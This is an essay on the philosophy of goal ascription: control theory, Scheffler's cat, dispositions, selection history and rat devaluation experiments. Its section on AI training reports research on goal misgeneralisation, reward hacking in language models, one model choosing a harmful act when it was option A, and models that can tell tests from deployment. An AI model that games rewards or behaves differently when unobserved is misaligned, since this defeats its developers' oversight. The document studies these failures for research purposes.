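Mr Smith would refuse a lift if he wanted exercise, but also if he wanted to calm down, break in his shoes or avoid getting into a stranger's car. Turning round for the newspaper machine is much better evidence, because none of the other hypotheses would lead us to expect it. The strength of a test therefore depends on how many rival goals would lead to the same response.

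Goals also come in levels. According to Powers, the nervous system is a hierarchy of control systems, in which the higher ones act by setting the reference levels of the lower ones. Mr Smith wants the newspaper to check the stock market, which he does so that he can retire comfortably at sixty. All three are goals of the same walk. Further disturbances can help tell them apart. If we read him the closing prices and he goes home, the newspaper was only a means. "He wants a newspaper" was correct but incomplete, and someone who relied on it would have mispredicted what he did once he knew the prices.

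Reference levels can also change. During a fever the body defends a higher temperature than usual, so a person who is already too warm shivers and asks for blankets. When the fever breaks, the same person sweats. A test shows only the temperature the body is defending that day. To predict what it will defend next week, we would have to know what resets the level. A driver resets a cruise control with a button, but an animal's level is reset by processes inside the animal, which the experimenter can't set directly.

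### The cat at the mousehole

Powers's test works best on systems that succeed, or at least keep correcting themselves. Israel Scheffler's objection concerns systems that do neither. He published it in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958) and again in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), and directed it mainly at Braithwaite's version of the theory.

Scheffler read Braithwaite as saying that we ascribe a goal to a system because we have seen similar behaviour lead to that outcome by various routes and despite various disturbances. The philosopher Lowell Nissen later called such accounts theories of "trial and success". They have no obvious way to explain goals that a system rarely or never reaches. A homing missile may follow a decoy even though its goal is the aircraft. Chemists may spend years looking for an element that does not exist, so their search cannot meet the requirement that several routes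 lead to the outcome. Feedback does not obviously help in this case, since the chemists cannot receive signals from a nonexistent element.

Scheffler considered the natural reply, which is to drop the requirement that the behaviour ever reaches the goal. This creates what he called the difficulty of multiple goals. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but nothing comes out. We say that the cat is waiting for a mouse. But if its behaviour need not end in catching one, the same crouching also fits the hypothesis that it is waiting for a bird, or any number of other hypotheses. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while his parents slept. He may have wanted milk, a cuddle or to play, but his parents could not find out which because they did not come.

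For most of us, the problem with the cat is practical, because there is a fact about what it is waiting for and we lack the evidence to tell. Tugby points out that the problem is worse for the system-property theorist. If patterns of behaviour are all there is to having a goal, and the cat's behaviour fits waiting for a mouse and waiting for a bird equally well, then nothing else can make it true that the cat is after a mouse. The theorist can't answer that the cat *intends* to catch a mouse, because the theory was meant to explain talk of goals without using words such as "intend".

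The objection is strongest against goals that do not show in the behaviour. The machine that overshoots the light also never reaches its goal, but it keeps turning back towards the light, and we can move the light and watch it turn again. A system can therefore fail to reach its goal without the goal being hard to identify. The crouching cat's goal is hard to identify because, in Scheffler's story, the cat crouches once, nothing happens, and nobody interferes.

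### What the cat would do if a mouse appeared

The obvious repair is to take into account what the cat *would* do. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield described this repair in 1976. Sommerhoff had already defined some of his terms this way in 1950, and Nagel used similar language in 1979. A statement about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise is a *counterfactual*. Tugby's version of the repaired theory is roughly that the cat's crouching has the goal of catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse that came out of the hole, adjusting its movements as necessary. The theory can now handle an empty mousehole, because the counterfactual can be true even if no mouse ever comes.

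But a system can have a goal even when the counterfactual in this definition is false. Suppose that the cat's owner would hand it a piece of salmon just as the mouse appeared. The cat would eat the salmon and ignore the mouse, so the counterfactual is false, yet the cat is waiting for a mouse. Nissen had similar examples, such as a man who wants to unlock a door but would give up if he saw how intimidating the lock was.

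The same pattern appears in a debate about *dispositions*, which are properties such as being fragile or soluble. In 1994 C. B. Martin challenged the idea that a wire is live if current would flow from it on contact with a conductor. He imagined a device that cuts the power whenever a conductor touches the wire, so that the wire is live until something touches it, but current would never flow. David Lewis answered that we should ask what would happen if the wire kept its relevant internal properties for long enough. Similarly, we could ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared and the cat's state of mind stayed the same. This resolves the salmon case, but it requires holding fixed a state of mind that nobody has yet described without mentioning goals.

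Lewis's repair does not deal with every counterexample. The philosopher Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses, so that it wounds its victims and hardly ever kills them. Its goal is to kill, but if we go by what it does, and what it would do with other victims, its goal appears to be to wound. Tugby suggests that the prey might cast unusual shadows that confuse the bird every time, in which case nothing inside the bird need change at the last moment.

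It may be true that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but in Scheffler's own example it would also go for a bowl of cream if somebody put one down nearby. If the first counterfactual shows that the cat was waiting for a mouse, the second should show that it was waiting for cream, which it was not. The definition therefore gives the cat a goal it lacks, whereas in the salmon example it misses a goal the cat has.

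These are good objections to a definition, but weaker reasons to think that experiments cannot identify the goal, since an experimenter can choose which counterfactuals to test. An experimenter who wanted to know whether a cat was waiting for a mouse would not offer it salmon at the same time. The bird of prey's goal might show if a wounded victim lay still within its reach, because a bird that wanted to kill would presumably strike again, and one that only wanted to wound would have no reason to. The example rules out identifying the goal by experiment only if we add that the bird would act in every possible situation as if it only wanted to wound. It is then hard to see what makes killing its goal, unless it is something inside the bird or in its history.

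Testing whether the cat is after the cream takes a different experiment. Asking what the cat would chase next tells us what it likes, and cats like many things, so we should ask what keeps it crouching where it is. We could move the smell and scratching of mice to a hole across the room and, separately, move the cream from the kitchen to the cellar. If the cat moves when the signs of mice move, but stays where it is when the cream moves, then mice are guiding the crouching and cream is not. This is Loeb's method again, and it does not require a mouse to appear. It also has the same limits, since a cat that follows the scratching may be after whatever scratches.

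### Why "unless something prevents it" is empty

A definition still has to allow for the salmon and the shadows. Woodfield considered adding to the definition that the behaviour would end in the goal if there were no obstacles. But it is hard to say what counts as an obstacle. A list would be endless, because it would have to include salmon, shadows, earthquakes, sudden deafness and everything else that might spoil a hunt.

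If we instead define an obstacle as anything that would stop the cat from catching the mouse, the definition amounts to saying that the cat would catch the mouse unless something made it not catch the mouse. It is equally true that the cat would catch a bird, and that the marble in the bowl would fly to the moon, unless something made them not do so. Every system meets this condition for every outcome, so we cannot use it to identify which outcome is the goal.

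Restricting the definition to "ideal conditions" leads to a similar problem. Tugby discusses another of Scheffler's examples, a dog shut in a cave that paws at the door. If somebody opened the door during a hard frost, the dog might feel the cold and stay inside. We could exclude this case because frost is not ideal for getting out, but that standard is relevant only if we have already decided that the dog wants to get out. If we had thought that it wanted to stay warm, we would have counted the frost as a good test and concluded that its goal was warmth.

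Whenever a prediction from a supposed goal fails, someone can save the hypothesis by calling the circumstances an obstacle. The hypothesis is testable only if we say beforehand which circumstances count as obstacles. For example, the prediction that the dog will leave when the door opens, provided it is above freezing outside, could turn out to be false.

A more modest version does not try to cover every case. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of cases. The cat, for example, would have to catch the mouse in enough of the situations in which one appeared. Tugby regards this as one of the more promising proposals, although it has problems of its own. It handles a rare piece of salmon or a hard frost well. It does not help with a bird that nearly always wounds, or with the cream, which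 the cat would also go for in a high proportion of cases.

### Goal-directedness as a real power

Tugby doubts that there is a satisfactory counterfactual definition, though he does not claim to have proved that one is impossible. He draws the same lesson that many philosophers drew about dispositions. They stopped trying to define fragility by what would happen to a glass if it were struck, and took it to be a real property of the glass that explains what would happen. They call such properties *powers* (the term is unrelated to William Powers). Tugby proposes that goal-directedness is also a power. It belongs to complex systems, and it differs from the fragility of a glass because the system can exercise it from many starting points and despite many disturbances.

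On Tugby's view, the cat would chase a mouse because it has the goal of catching one, whereas the counterfactual theory says it has the goal because it would chase one. Behaviour and counterfactuals are then evidence of a goal, but having the goal does not consist in them. This explains how a system can have a goal and fail to achieve it. A cat can have the power to catch mice at a hole from which none ever comes, just as a glass can be fragile for a century without breaking. The salmon and the shadows interfere with the exercise of the cat's power without removing it.

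The philosopher David Armstrong objected that if a power's outcome never happens, the power points to something that does not exist. Tugby answers that a power is directed at a *type* of outcome, such as dissolving or catching a mouse, and that types exist even if they never have an instance. This is a form of Platonism, which other defenders of powers reject. His view also has trouble with impossible goals. Someone can try to fly a spaceship faster than light, or to prove a false mathematical conjecture, but it is odd to say that anyone has the power to do either. Tugby thinks his Platonism may deal with the spaceship, but probably not with the conjecture.

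If Tugby is right, there is a fact about the cat's goal while it crouches, so the most radical reading of the retrospective objection, that we make the goal up in hindsight, is wrong. His view also explains why a single failed prediction should not make us abandon a hypothesis about a goal, just as we would not call a glass unbreakable because it once survived a fall onto a cushion.

Tugby's account does much less for someone who wants to know which goal a system has. His answer to Scheffler, which he describes as metaphysical, is that the goal is whatever outcome the system's characteristic powers are directed towards. But the cat has the power to catch mice, the power to catch birds and the power to find its way to cream at the same time, and we want to know which it is exercising when it crouches. Tugby does distinguish active powers from latent ones, as with a missile in flight and a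 missile in its storage bay. But we can see that a missile has left its bay, whereas the cat looks the same whichever power is active. To find out, we would have to move the scratching across the room and see how the cat responds, as before.

Such an explanation may also explain too little. "The cat catches mice because it has a power directed at catching mice" sounds like Bernard's example of explaining opium's effect by its sleep-inducing virtue. Tugby can reply that the power he has in mind is richer, since it implies that the cat will find new routes and overcome obstacles. He also thinks that such powers rest on more basic properties of the system. The first reply is fair, but it adds only the plasticity and persistence that Braithwaite and Nagel had already described.

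Tugby holds that the bird that always wounds can still have the power to kill, provided that it has the right anatomical and psychological features, so the additional evidence would have to come from those features. We could examine its talons and find them strong enough to kill. But a bird that only wanted to wound might have the same talons, so we would learn what the bird could do but not what it was trying to do. The psychological features might settle the matter, but we would first need to know what they are and how to find them.

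## The view that selection or training history fixes the goal

Ehring's bird of prey wounds its victims but hardly ever kills them, and we cannot tell from its strikes or its talons whether it is trying to kill. A biologist would probably ask about the bird's evolutionary history. If its ancestors survived because their strikes killed animals they could eat, then striking is for killing, even if this bird rarely kills. On the historical view, a behaviour is for whatever the process that produced it makes it for, whether that process is natural selection in an animal or training in an artificial agent.

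### What a trait is for

Larry Wright gave this view its first developed philosophical defence in 1973. By 1976 he had condensed it into a formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out. The function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is only a side effect, because it does not explain why animals have hearts. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that much of the literature in the twenty years after Wright proposed his idea had in effect refined it.

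Wright's formula needed refining. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole, and the current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and he keeps gripping because it does, so by Wright's formula the function of his grip is to let the current through. Wright later added that the consequence must be good, which in biology means adaptive. The formula also does not cover malfunction. A heart too diseased to pump does not have pumping as a consequence, so it fails the first condition, but a doctor would still say it is supposed to pump.

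The philosophers Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan avoided both problems by referring directly to natural selection. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (2022; first published in 1991) defined the proper function of a part, roughly, as whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors spread their genes, and so caused selection to favour the genes for that part. A diseased heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped. Millikan offered a similar account as a theory of what functions are, not as an analysis of how people use the word, while Neander thought such an analysis still had an important role. Some versions of the theory count only recent selection, to explain why penguins' flippers are no longer for flying even though penguins descend from birds that flew.

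### From functions to goals

Neander and Millikan were defining functions. The goal of a behaviour can differ from its function, but the two often seem to coincide. Okasha points out that it makes practically no difference whether we call attracting mates the function of a bird's dance or its goal. The philosopher David Papineau gave a similar historical account of desires, on which a desire is for food if selection favoured the ability to form such desires because they led people to get food.

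A historical account of goals has some advantages over Braithwaite's and Nagel's. It doesn't attribute a goal to the marble in the bowl, because the marble has no ancestors that survived by rolling to the bottom. It can also explain why the crouching cat is waiting for a mouse and not for cream. Earlier cats that crouched at small holes caught mice there, and presumably never found cream. The cat's goal is still to catch a mouse even if it waits all night and none appears. The account also doesn't need a future event to cause the crouching, because it explains the crouching by what happened to the cat's ancestors.

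The account also answers the retrospective objection, which depends on the assumption that a natural system's behaviour is the only evidence of its goal. If history fixes the goal, the goal is settled before the behaviour starts, and someone who knew enough about an animal's ancestors could work out its goal without watching it.

Chance duplicates pose a problem for the historical view. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles that produced an exact physical duplicate of him, known as Swampman. A cat formed in the same way would crouch at mouseholes and pounce like any other cat, but on the historical view its crouching would have no goal. Defenders reply that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable, because in nature nothing so well organised arises by chance. Fred Dretske imagined a chance duplicate of his old car, with a fuel gauge that does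 not move when the fuel runs down. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it is not broken, although we are tempted to say that it is.

Dretske's reply may save the definition, but it does not help predict what the duplicate cat will do. That depends on the cat's present state and its surroundings, so history matters for prediction only as evidence about that state, and it could be good or bad evidence.

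A rival theory, presented in the Brains Blog's *Rethinking Functions*, reverses the order of explanation by defining a trait's function as its regular contribution to the organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. On this theory, we have to know the goals before we can work out the functions.

### The plankton under the lamps

Wright did not think that history settles the goal. He held that the goal of the plankton in his example was constant light, although the function of their movement was to maintain a constant supply of oxygen, which normally varies with the sunlight. If he was right about the biology, someone who knew only the history would wrongly expect the plankton to stay put when a lamp came on over water with plenty of oxygen at every depth. If the benefit is instead escape from predators, as Okasha thinks more likely, that person would still predict their behaviour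 wrongly, because the plankton would presumably respond to the lamp even in a tank with no predators.

Okasha also questions Wright's claim that the function of a behaviour can be a later consequence of its goal. Suppose a behaviour *b* brings about its goal *g*, and *g* brings about *c*, which helps the animal survive. If selection favoured *b* because it led to *c*, then it also favoured *b* because it led to *g*, since *b* led to *c* through *g*. Which link in such a chain we call the function is partly a matter of convention. In these cases we can therefore always call *g* the function, so the function need not differ from the goal.

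This defends the link between functions and goals, but it makes history a worse guide to either. If plankton are safer in dim water because predators cannot see them there, then moving to dim light keeps them unseen, which keeps them alive, and selection favoured the movement because of all three effects. We know which effect to call the goal only because someone has tested the plankton with lamps.

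### The frog and the speck

Philosophers have debated this difficulty for decades using the example of a frog. A frog catches flies by snapping at anything small, dark and moving, and it would also snap at a dark pellet flicked past it. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the frog's goal is to catch flies, or food, but not if its goal is to catch small, dark, moving things. We cannot tell which goal it has by watching it snap, and the historical view was supposed to settle the question.

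Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that selection history does not fix the goal. Suppose for simplicity that, where frogs evolved, flies were the only small, dark, moving things. Then snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so selection could not have favoured one over the other.

According to Artiga's *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (2011), the most common reply relies on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. There was selection of hearts that thump, but the selection was for pumping, because thumping made no difference to whether an animal survived. So even when two features always occur together, selection can be for only one of them.

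The distinction excludes the thumping, but Griffiths and Goode, and Neander, argued in 1995 that it doesn't settle what the frog's goal is. Responding to small, dark, moving things got frogs fed, and the response spread for that reason, so both the responding and the feeding helped to cause the selection. Neander compares this to an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground, where it finds richer summer pasture and becomes healthier and more likely to breed. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects.

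Defenders of the historical view therefore need a further rule for choosing one link in the chain, and they have proposed incompatible ones. Millikan picks what had to be in front of a frog for snapping to do it any good, which is food. Neander picks what the frog's visual system could respond to, which is something small, dark and moving, since the system cannot detect nutrients. Nicholas Agar's answer is small, dark, moving food. Papineau thinks there may be no single right answer for an animal this simple, and Dennett sees no problem in that. They could all agree about every event in the history of frogs and still disagree about the answer.

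The choice of rule affects what we predict. Paul Pietroski imagined animals called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. They enjoy seeing red so much that they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that red produces in a kimu represents a place without snorf, and she accepts this result. But if a red flag stood among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it.

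Neander's rule handles the flag correctly because it takes account of what kimu can detect. A zoologist would have to find out what they can detect by experimenting on living kimu or examining their eyes and brains, since their ancestors' escape from the snorf would not reveal it.

### A coin at the end of the level

Training, like natural selection, keeps what has worked. But an agent is scored only in situations that occur in training. If two objectives call for the same actions in all of those situations, as with the simulated mouse whose cheese was always in the same corner, the scores support both equally. The historical view faces this problem even though developers can record every step of training, whereas nobody has a complete record of the evolution of frogs.

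*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, a failure in which a trained agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended.

Their best-known experiment used a video game called CoinRun and a neural network that is tiny by today's standards. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin ended the level and earned 10 points, the only points available. The layout changed from level to level, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The experimenters then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

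Even an agent that ignores coins will bump into some of them. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in the same way on 100,000 levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a baseline agent that reached the coin only in passing got it 55.50 per cent of the time. The first figure therefore does not by itself show even a moderate interest in coins.

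The disagreement about the frog also applies to this agent. Running right earned reward only because there was a coin at the end, so a rule like Millikan's implies that the agent's goal was to get coins and that it runs past them by mistake. But the agent got the coins by running right, so we could equally say that training favoured running right. Developers who read the training record and concluded that the goal was coins would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

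Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept moving right. Training had also produced a second component, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So one training history produced two components that tracked different things, neither of which was the coin.

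In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Its rewards had not favoured colour over shape, because the line had always been both yellow and diagonal. The preference must have come from the network's design or from how it learned.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or come up more often. They rewarded one agent only for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the mazes instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. The researchers compare this with human beings, who were selected for leaving descendants but tend to care more about food and love.

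### Language models with the same training and different goals

Researchers have since reproduced the effect in language models, which matters because small game-playing agents are weak evidence about the language models of 2026. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained small open models on multiple-choice maths questions in which the correct answer was always option A. Every rewarded answer was correct. They then tested the models on questions with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the share of its answers that were A rose from 26 to 94 per cent.

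The models could still do at least some of the maths. In about two thirds of the test questions, according to another model that acted as judge, Qwen2.5-3B worked out the correct answer and then chose a wrong option. Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between a harmful act and honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful act in 84 per cent of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Someone who had seen only one of these arrangements could have been quite wrong about the model's values. Swapping the options works in the same way as Loeb's placing of the leaves at the wrong end of the tube.

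Some larger Qwen2.5 models had the same training and went on answering correctly. Since the rewards were the same, the difference must come from how the models differed before training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give a mathematical reason to expect such differences. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies and show that, in this idealised case, reinforcement learning gradually eliminates every policy that scores below the best. If several policies tie for the best score, training increases the lead of the one that was most likely at the start.

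A defender of the historical view can reply that a model's history includes everything it learned before it was trained with rewards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The affordability model went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the America model took more pro-American positions on political questions. Because both models were trained on the same conversations, nobody could have predicted this difference from the conversations alone.

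But it is hard to know which effects of a long training history will last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related settings, but that these effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. By contrast, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* found that documents followed by example conversations gave Gemini 3 Flash traits that also appeared outside the training conditions. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies when training a model on some values will also lead it to act on others. If such predictions become reliable, a training record will be useful evidence of a model's goals, because researchers will have tested many models and learned which histories lead to which behaviour.

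### How much variation is enough

Developers can also vary the training so that the rival goals no longer coincide. This works well in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralisation became much rarer once 2 per cent of the training levels had coins in random places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent could learn to collect coins anywhere in a level if the coins in training appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent. Langosco and colleagues had less success with mazes. They trained an agent to find cheese placed anywhere within a region in the top right corner, and it kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

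Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little variation may not be enough. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one. Let α be the proportion of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose scores range from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops a little short of the best possible score. If it can stop anywhere within a margin ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at an agent with the wrong goal. With a margin of 0.02, this can still happen when one level in a hundred is distinguishing.

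The theorem shows only that such an agent is possible, but the experiments produced some by training agents in three kinds of simulated maze. In two of them, agents given ordinary training on random levels learned the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

They also tried methods that search for levels on which the agent has high *regret*, meaning it scores far below the best possible score. A simulated mouse that always heads for the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so these methods train it on more levels of that kind. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version worked when 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. But in a maze with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret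 badly. When there were no distinguishing levels, a method could still succeed if it could create some by editing other levels.

Variation can therefore rule out many wrong goals, even ones the trainers have not thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once the trainers find situations that distinguish the intended goal from wrong ones, they can train the agent in them, and that the reward is correct there. Correcting a goal in one kind of situation may leave it unchanged in others. Mishra and colleagues gave their models 200 further steps of training with shuffled answers. Some models recovered, but Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A for about 84 per cent of questions on subjects such as biology and logic in two of its three training runs.

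Developers also cannot vary a feature that every training situation shares and later use lacks. Barzdukas and colleagues built models that could treat a question differently depending on a label in front of it. When they rewarded correct answers to questions with one label, the models learned to refuse the same questions with the other label. The labels were artificial, but there is extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. A model that behaves well in training and differently afterwards would earn the same rewards as one that continues to behave well. Developers could not tell the two apart from even a complete training record, and would have to look for a difference in the models themselves.

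## The view that the goal is a state inside the system

A driver can look at the dashboard to see what speed the cruise control will hold, without waiting for a hill. Some philosophers and biologists think that every system with a goal contains something like this setting. On their view, this internal state exists before the behaviour starts and helps to cause it, so anyone who could read the state would know the goal in advance. That would answer the retrospective objection more directly than disturbing the system or studying its history would, but only if such a state exists and we can recognise it.

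### Programmes and representations

Mayr thought the state was a programme. Okasha explains that Mayr was mainly thinking of instructions in an animal's DNA. Mayr called a programme closed if the genes fix all of it and open if learning can modify it, and he thought most complex animal behaviour came from open programmes. On his view, behaviour is goal-directed because a programme starts it, and feedback only makes the behaviour more precise. The salmon whose home stream has dried up is no problem for Mayr, because the salmon still has the programme.

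Okasha thinks the programme is at best a metaphor. The genes active in a cell often depend on its surroundings, so the genome looks less like a fixed list of instructions than like one of many things that interact as an animal grows.

Andrew Woodfield argued in 1976 that our core idea of a goal is something an agent wants, and that we extend it to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Frederick Adams explored a related idea in 1979, which Tugby describes as the view that a goal-directed system always contains a representation of its goal. On this view, the representation determines the goal, even if the system never reaches it. Scheffler's cat is waiting for a mouse rather than cream because something in the cat represents catching a mouse.

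Okasha prefers a version of this view to Mayr's. He says an inner state representing the goal can guide behaviour as the reference level does in Powers's theory. The representation need not be conscious, since cognitive scientists explain much of what brains do by representations that nobody is aware of.

The obvious difficulty is that many systems seem too simple to represent anything. Nagel's example was a tadpole growing into a frog. He saw no useful sense in which the tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire to be a frog or a belief about how to become one. Okasha concedes that covering such cases would mean saying that genes represent the adult animal, which is more controversial than saying that brain states represent things. The view could still be true of cats even if it is false of tadpoles. We would then have to give up the idea that all the processes people call goal-directed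 have something in common, which Okasha is prepared to do.

We also can't assume that an animal has a representation because it behaves as if it had one. *Portia* spiders will take a long detour to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. They seem to scan the ground before setting out, as if planning a route, but according to Okasha, experiments have shown that they don't plan one. At each moment the spider chooses its direction by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and this simple rule takes it round the obstacle. Its nervous system therefore contains no planned route.

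### Nagel's objection

Nagel's main objection to Mayr was that nobody can see the programme. He thought people reliably judge what a process aims at without seeing its programme, so they must base their judgements on something else. He also thought Mayr's definition included processes that are not goal-directed. The knee reflex, for example, is programmed but does not seem to be directed at a goal.

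Okasha replies that the argument about seeing the programme rests on a confusion between what a goal is and how we know it. People recognised gold by its colour and weight for thousands of years before anyone knew the atomic structure that makes it gold.

This reply is correct, but like Tugby's account of powers, it answers only the claim that we make goals up in hindsight. If we can learn about a cat's inner state only by watching what the cat does, the reply does not help us know its goal in advance. A defender of inner states also needs a way to detect them. One way is to design an experiment whose result depends on whether the animal represents the outcome, as psychologists have done with rats.

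### Making the food unattractive

Psychologists who study animals often use "goal-directed" more strictly than Nagel did, reserving it for actions that come from something like a desire for an outcome and a belief about how to get it. Okasha reports two criteria proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. The action must depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, and on whether the action causes that outcome.

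Suppose a hungry rat in a box has learned to press a lever that delivers food. It may remember that pressing produces food, and press because it wants some. Or the food may have strengthened a connection between being in the box and pressing, so the rat can press without remembering the food. We could not find out which is true just by watching it press.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell. Their method is now called *outcome devaluation*.

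1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind that did not depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever, and gave a control group an aversion to the free food.
3. They then let both groups press the lever, but pressing no longer produced anything.

The rats with an aversion to the food from the lever pressed it less than the control group did. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) explains that the aversion came from lithium chloride injections, which made the rats ill after they had eaten.

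The test involved no food, so the rats could not learn during it that the lever now gave them something disgusting. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked, so to press less, a rat had to combine what it had learned about the lever with what it had learned about the food. Illness alone does not explain the difference, because the control rats had acquired an aversion too. Adams and Dickinson confirmed afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

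This is good evidence that a memory of the food helped control the pressing. It also counts against the retrospective objection, because the experimenters could tell what the rats had been pressing for without giving them any food during the test.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that devaluing the food slows rats' lever pressing after moderate training, but not after much longer training. The usual explanation is that the overtrained rats press out of habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, points out that such a rat keeps pressing even though it would reject the food if offered it. So two rats can press the same lever, and have earned the same food by doing so, although only one of them is pressing to get the food.

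The number of rewards does not determine whether a rat forms a habit. In Bouton's laboratory, rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone were still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054 rewards. About 360 can be enough to create a habit when rats are free to press throughout a long session. In another experiment, rats formed a habit if they could earn food during every tone but not if they could earn it during only half the tones, even though both groups received the same number of rewards. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

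### What the devaluation test can miss

Bouton's later experiments show that a rat with a habit can still have a representation of the food. His group trained rats until devaluation had no effect on them, then gave some of them an unexpected meal of a different food just before the test. These rats pressed less if they had an aversion to the food from the lever. Moving rats to a different box could have the same effect. The rats had evidently kept the knowledge that pressing produced the food, but were not using it in the place where they had formed the habit. Someone who tested them only there would have wrongly predicted what they did elsewhere.

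A rat may also keep pressing because it has not found out that it now dislikes the food. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single session in which this earned them sugar solution, half received an injection that made them ill straight away. The others received it six hours later, too late to put rats off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats that had been made ill straight away performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats were made ill straight away, and some of them tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats also performed the first action less. The others seem to have still been working for sugar because they did not yet know how bad it would taste.

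Positive results can also mislead. Balleine and colleagues attribute the immediate drop in the second action to a different process, in which signals close to the reward affect the animal directly. If they are right, a rat can slow down without considering what its action would produce, and the first action, which is further from the reward, is the better place to look for a represented goal.

The same problems arise with people, even though they can tell us what they want. In several experiments, people learned to press keys for two kinds of snack and then ate one of them until they were full. Many kept pressing the key for that snack, and researchers concluded that they were acting out of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment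 with money, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participants money. Most of the 107 participants behaved as if they were pursuing a goal, whether they had trained for one day or three. Apparent habits were more common among those who had misunderstood the change, or on whom it had less effect. Before concluding that someone is not pursuing a goal, an experimenter needs to check that that person no longer wants the outcome.

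We can't tell exactly what the animal represents, even from a perfect devaluation test. Sugar pellets have a taste, a smell and a texture, and illness could put a rat off all of these. If the rat then presses less, we know that it was pressing for the pellets or for something about them, but we don't know whether it would have pressed as much for sugar water. Giving it an aversion to sugar water alone and testing it again would rule out some possibilities but leave others.

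The test also does not show where in the brain the representation is. Earlier work suggested that, in the rat's frontal cortex, the prelimbic area controls goal-directed actions and the infralimbic area controls habits. Bouton's group trained rats extensively on one response and moderately on another, then used drugs to inactivate each area in turn. Inactivating the infralimbic area reduced only the extensively trained response, as expected, but the devaluation test showed that this response was goal-directed. Bouton concludes that the area may matter for any extensively trained behaviour, whether or not it is a habit. Because long training usually produces habits, it had been easy to mistake a role in extensively trained behaviour for a role in habit.

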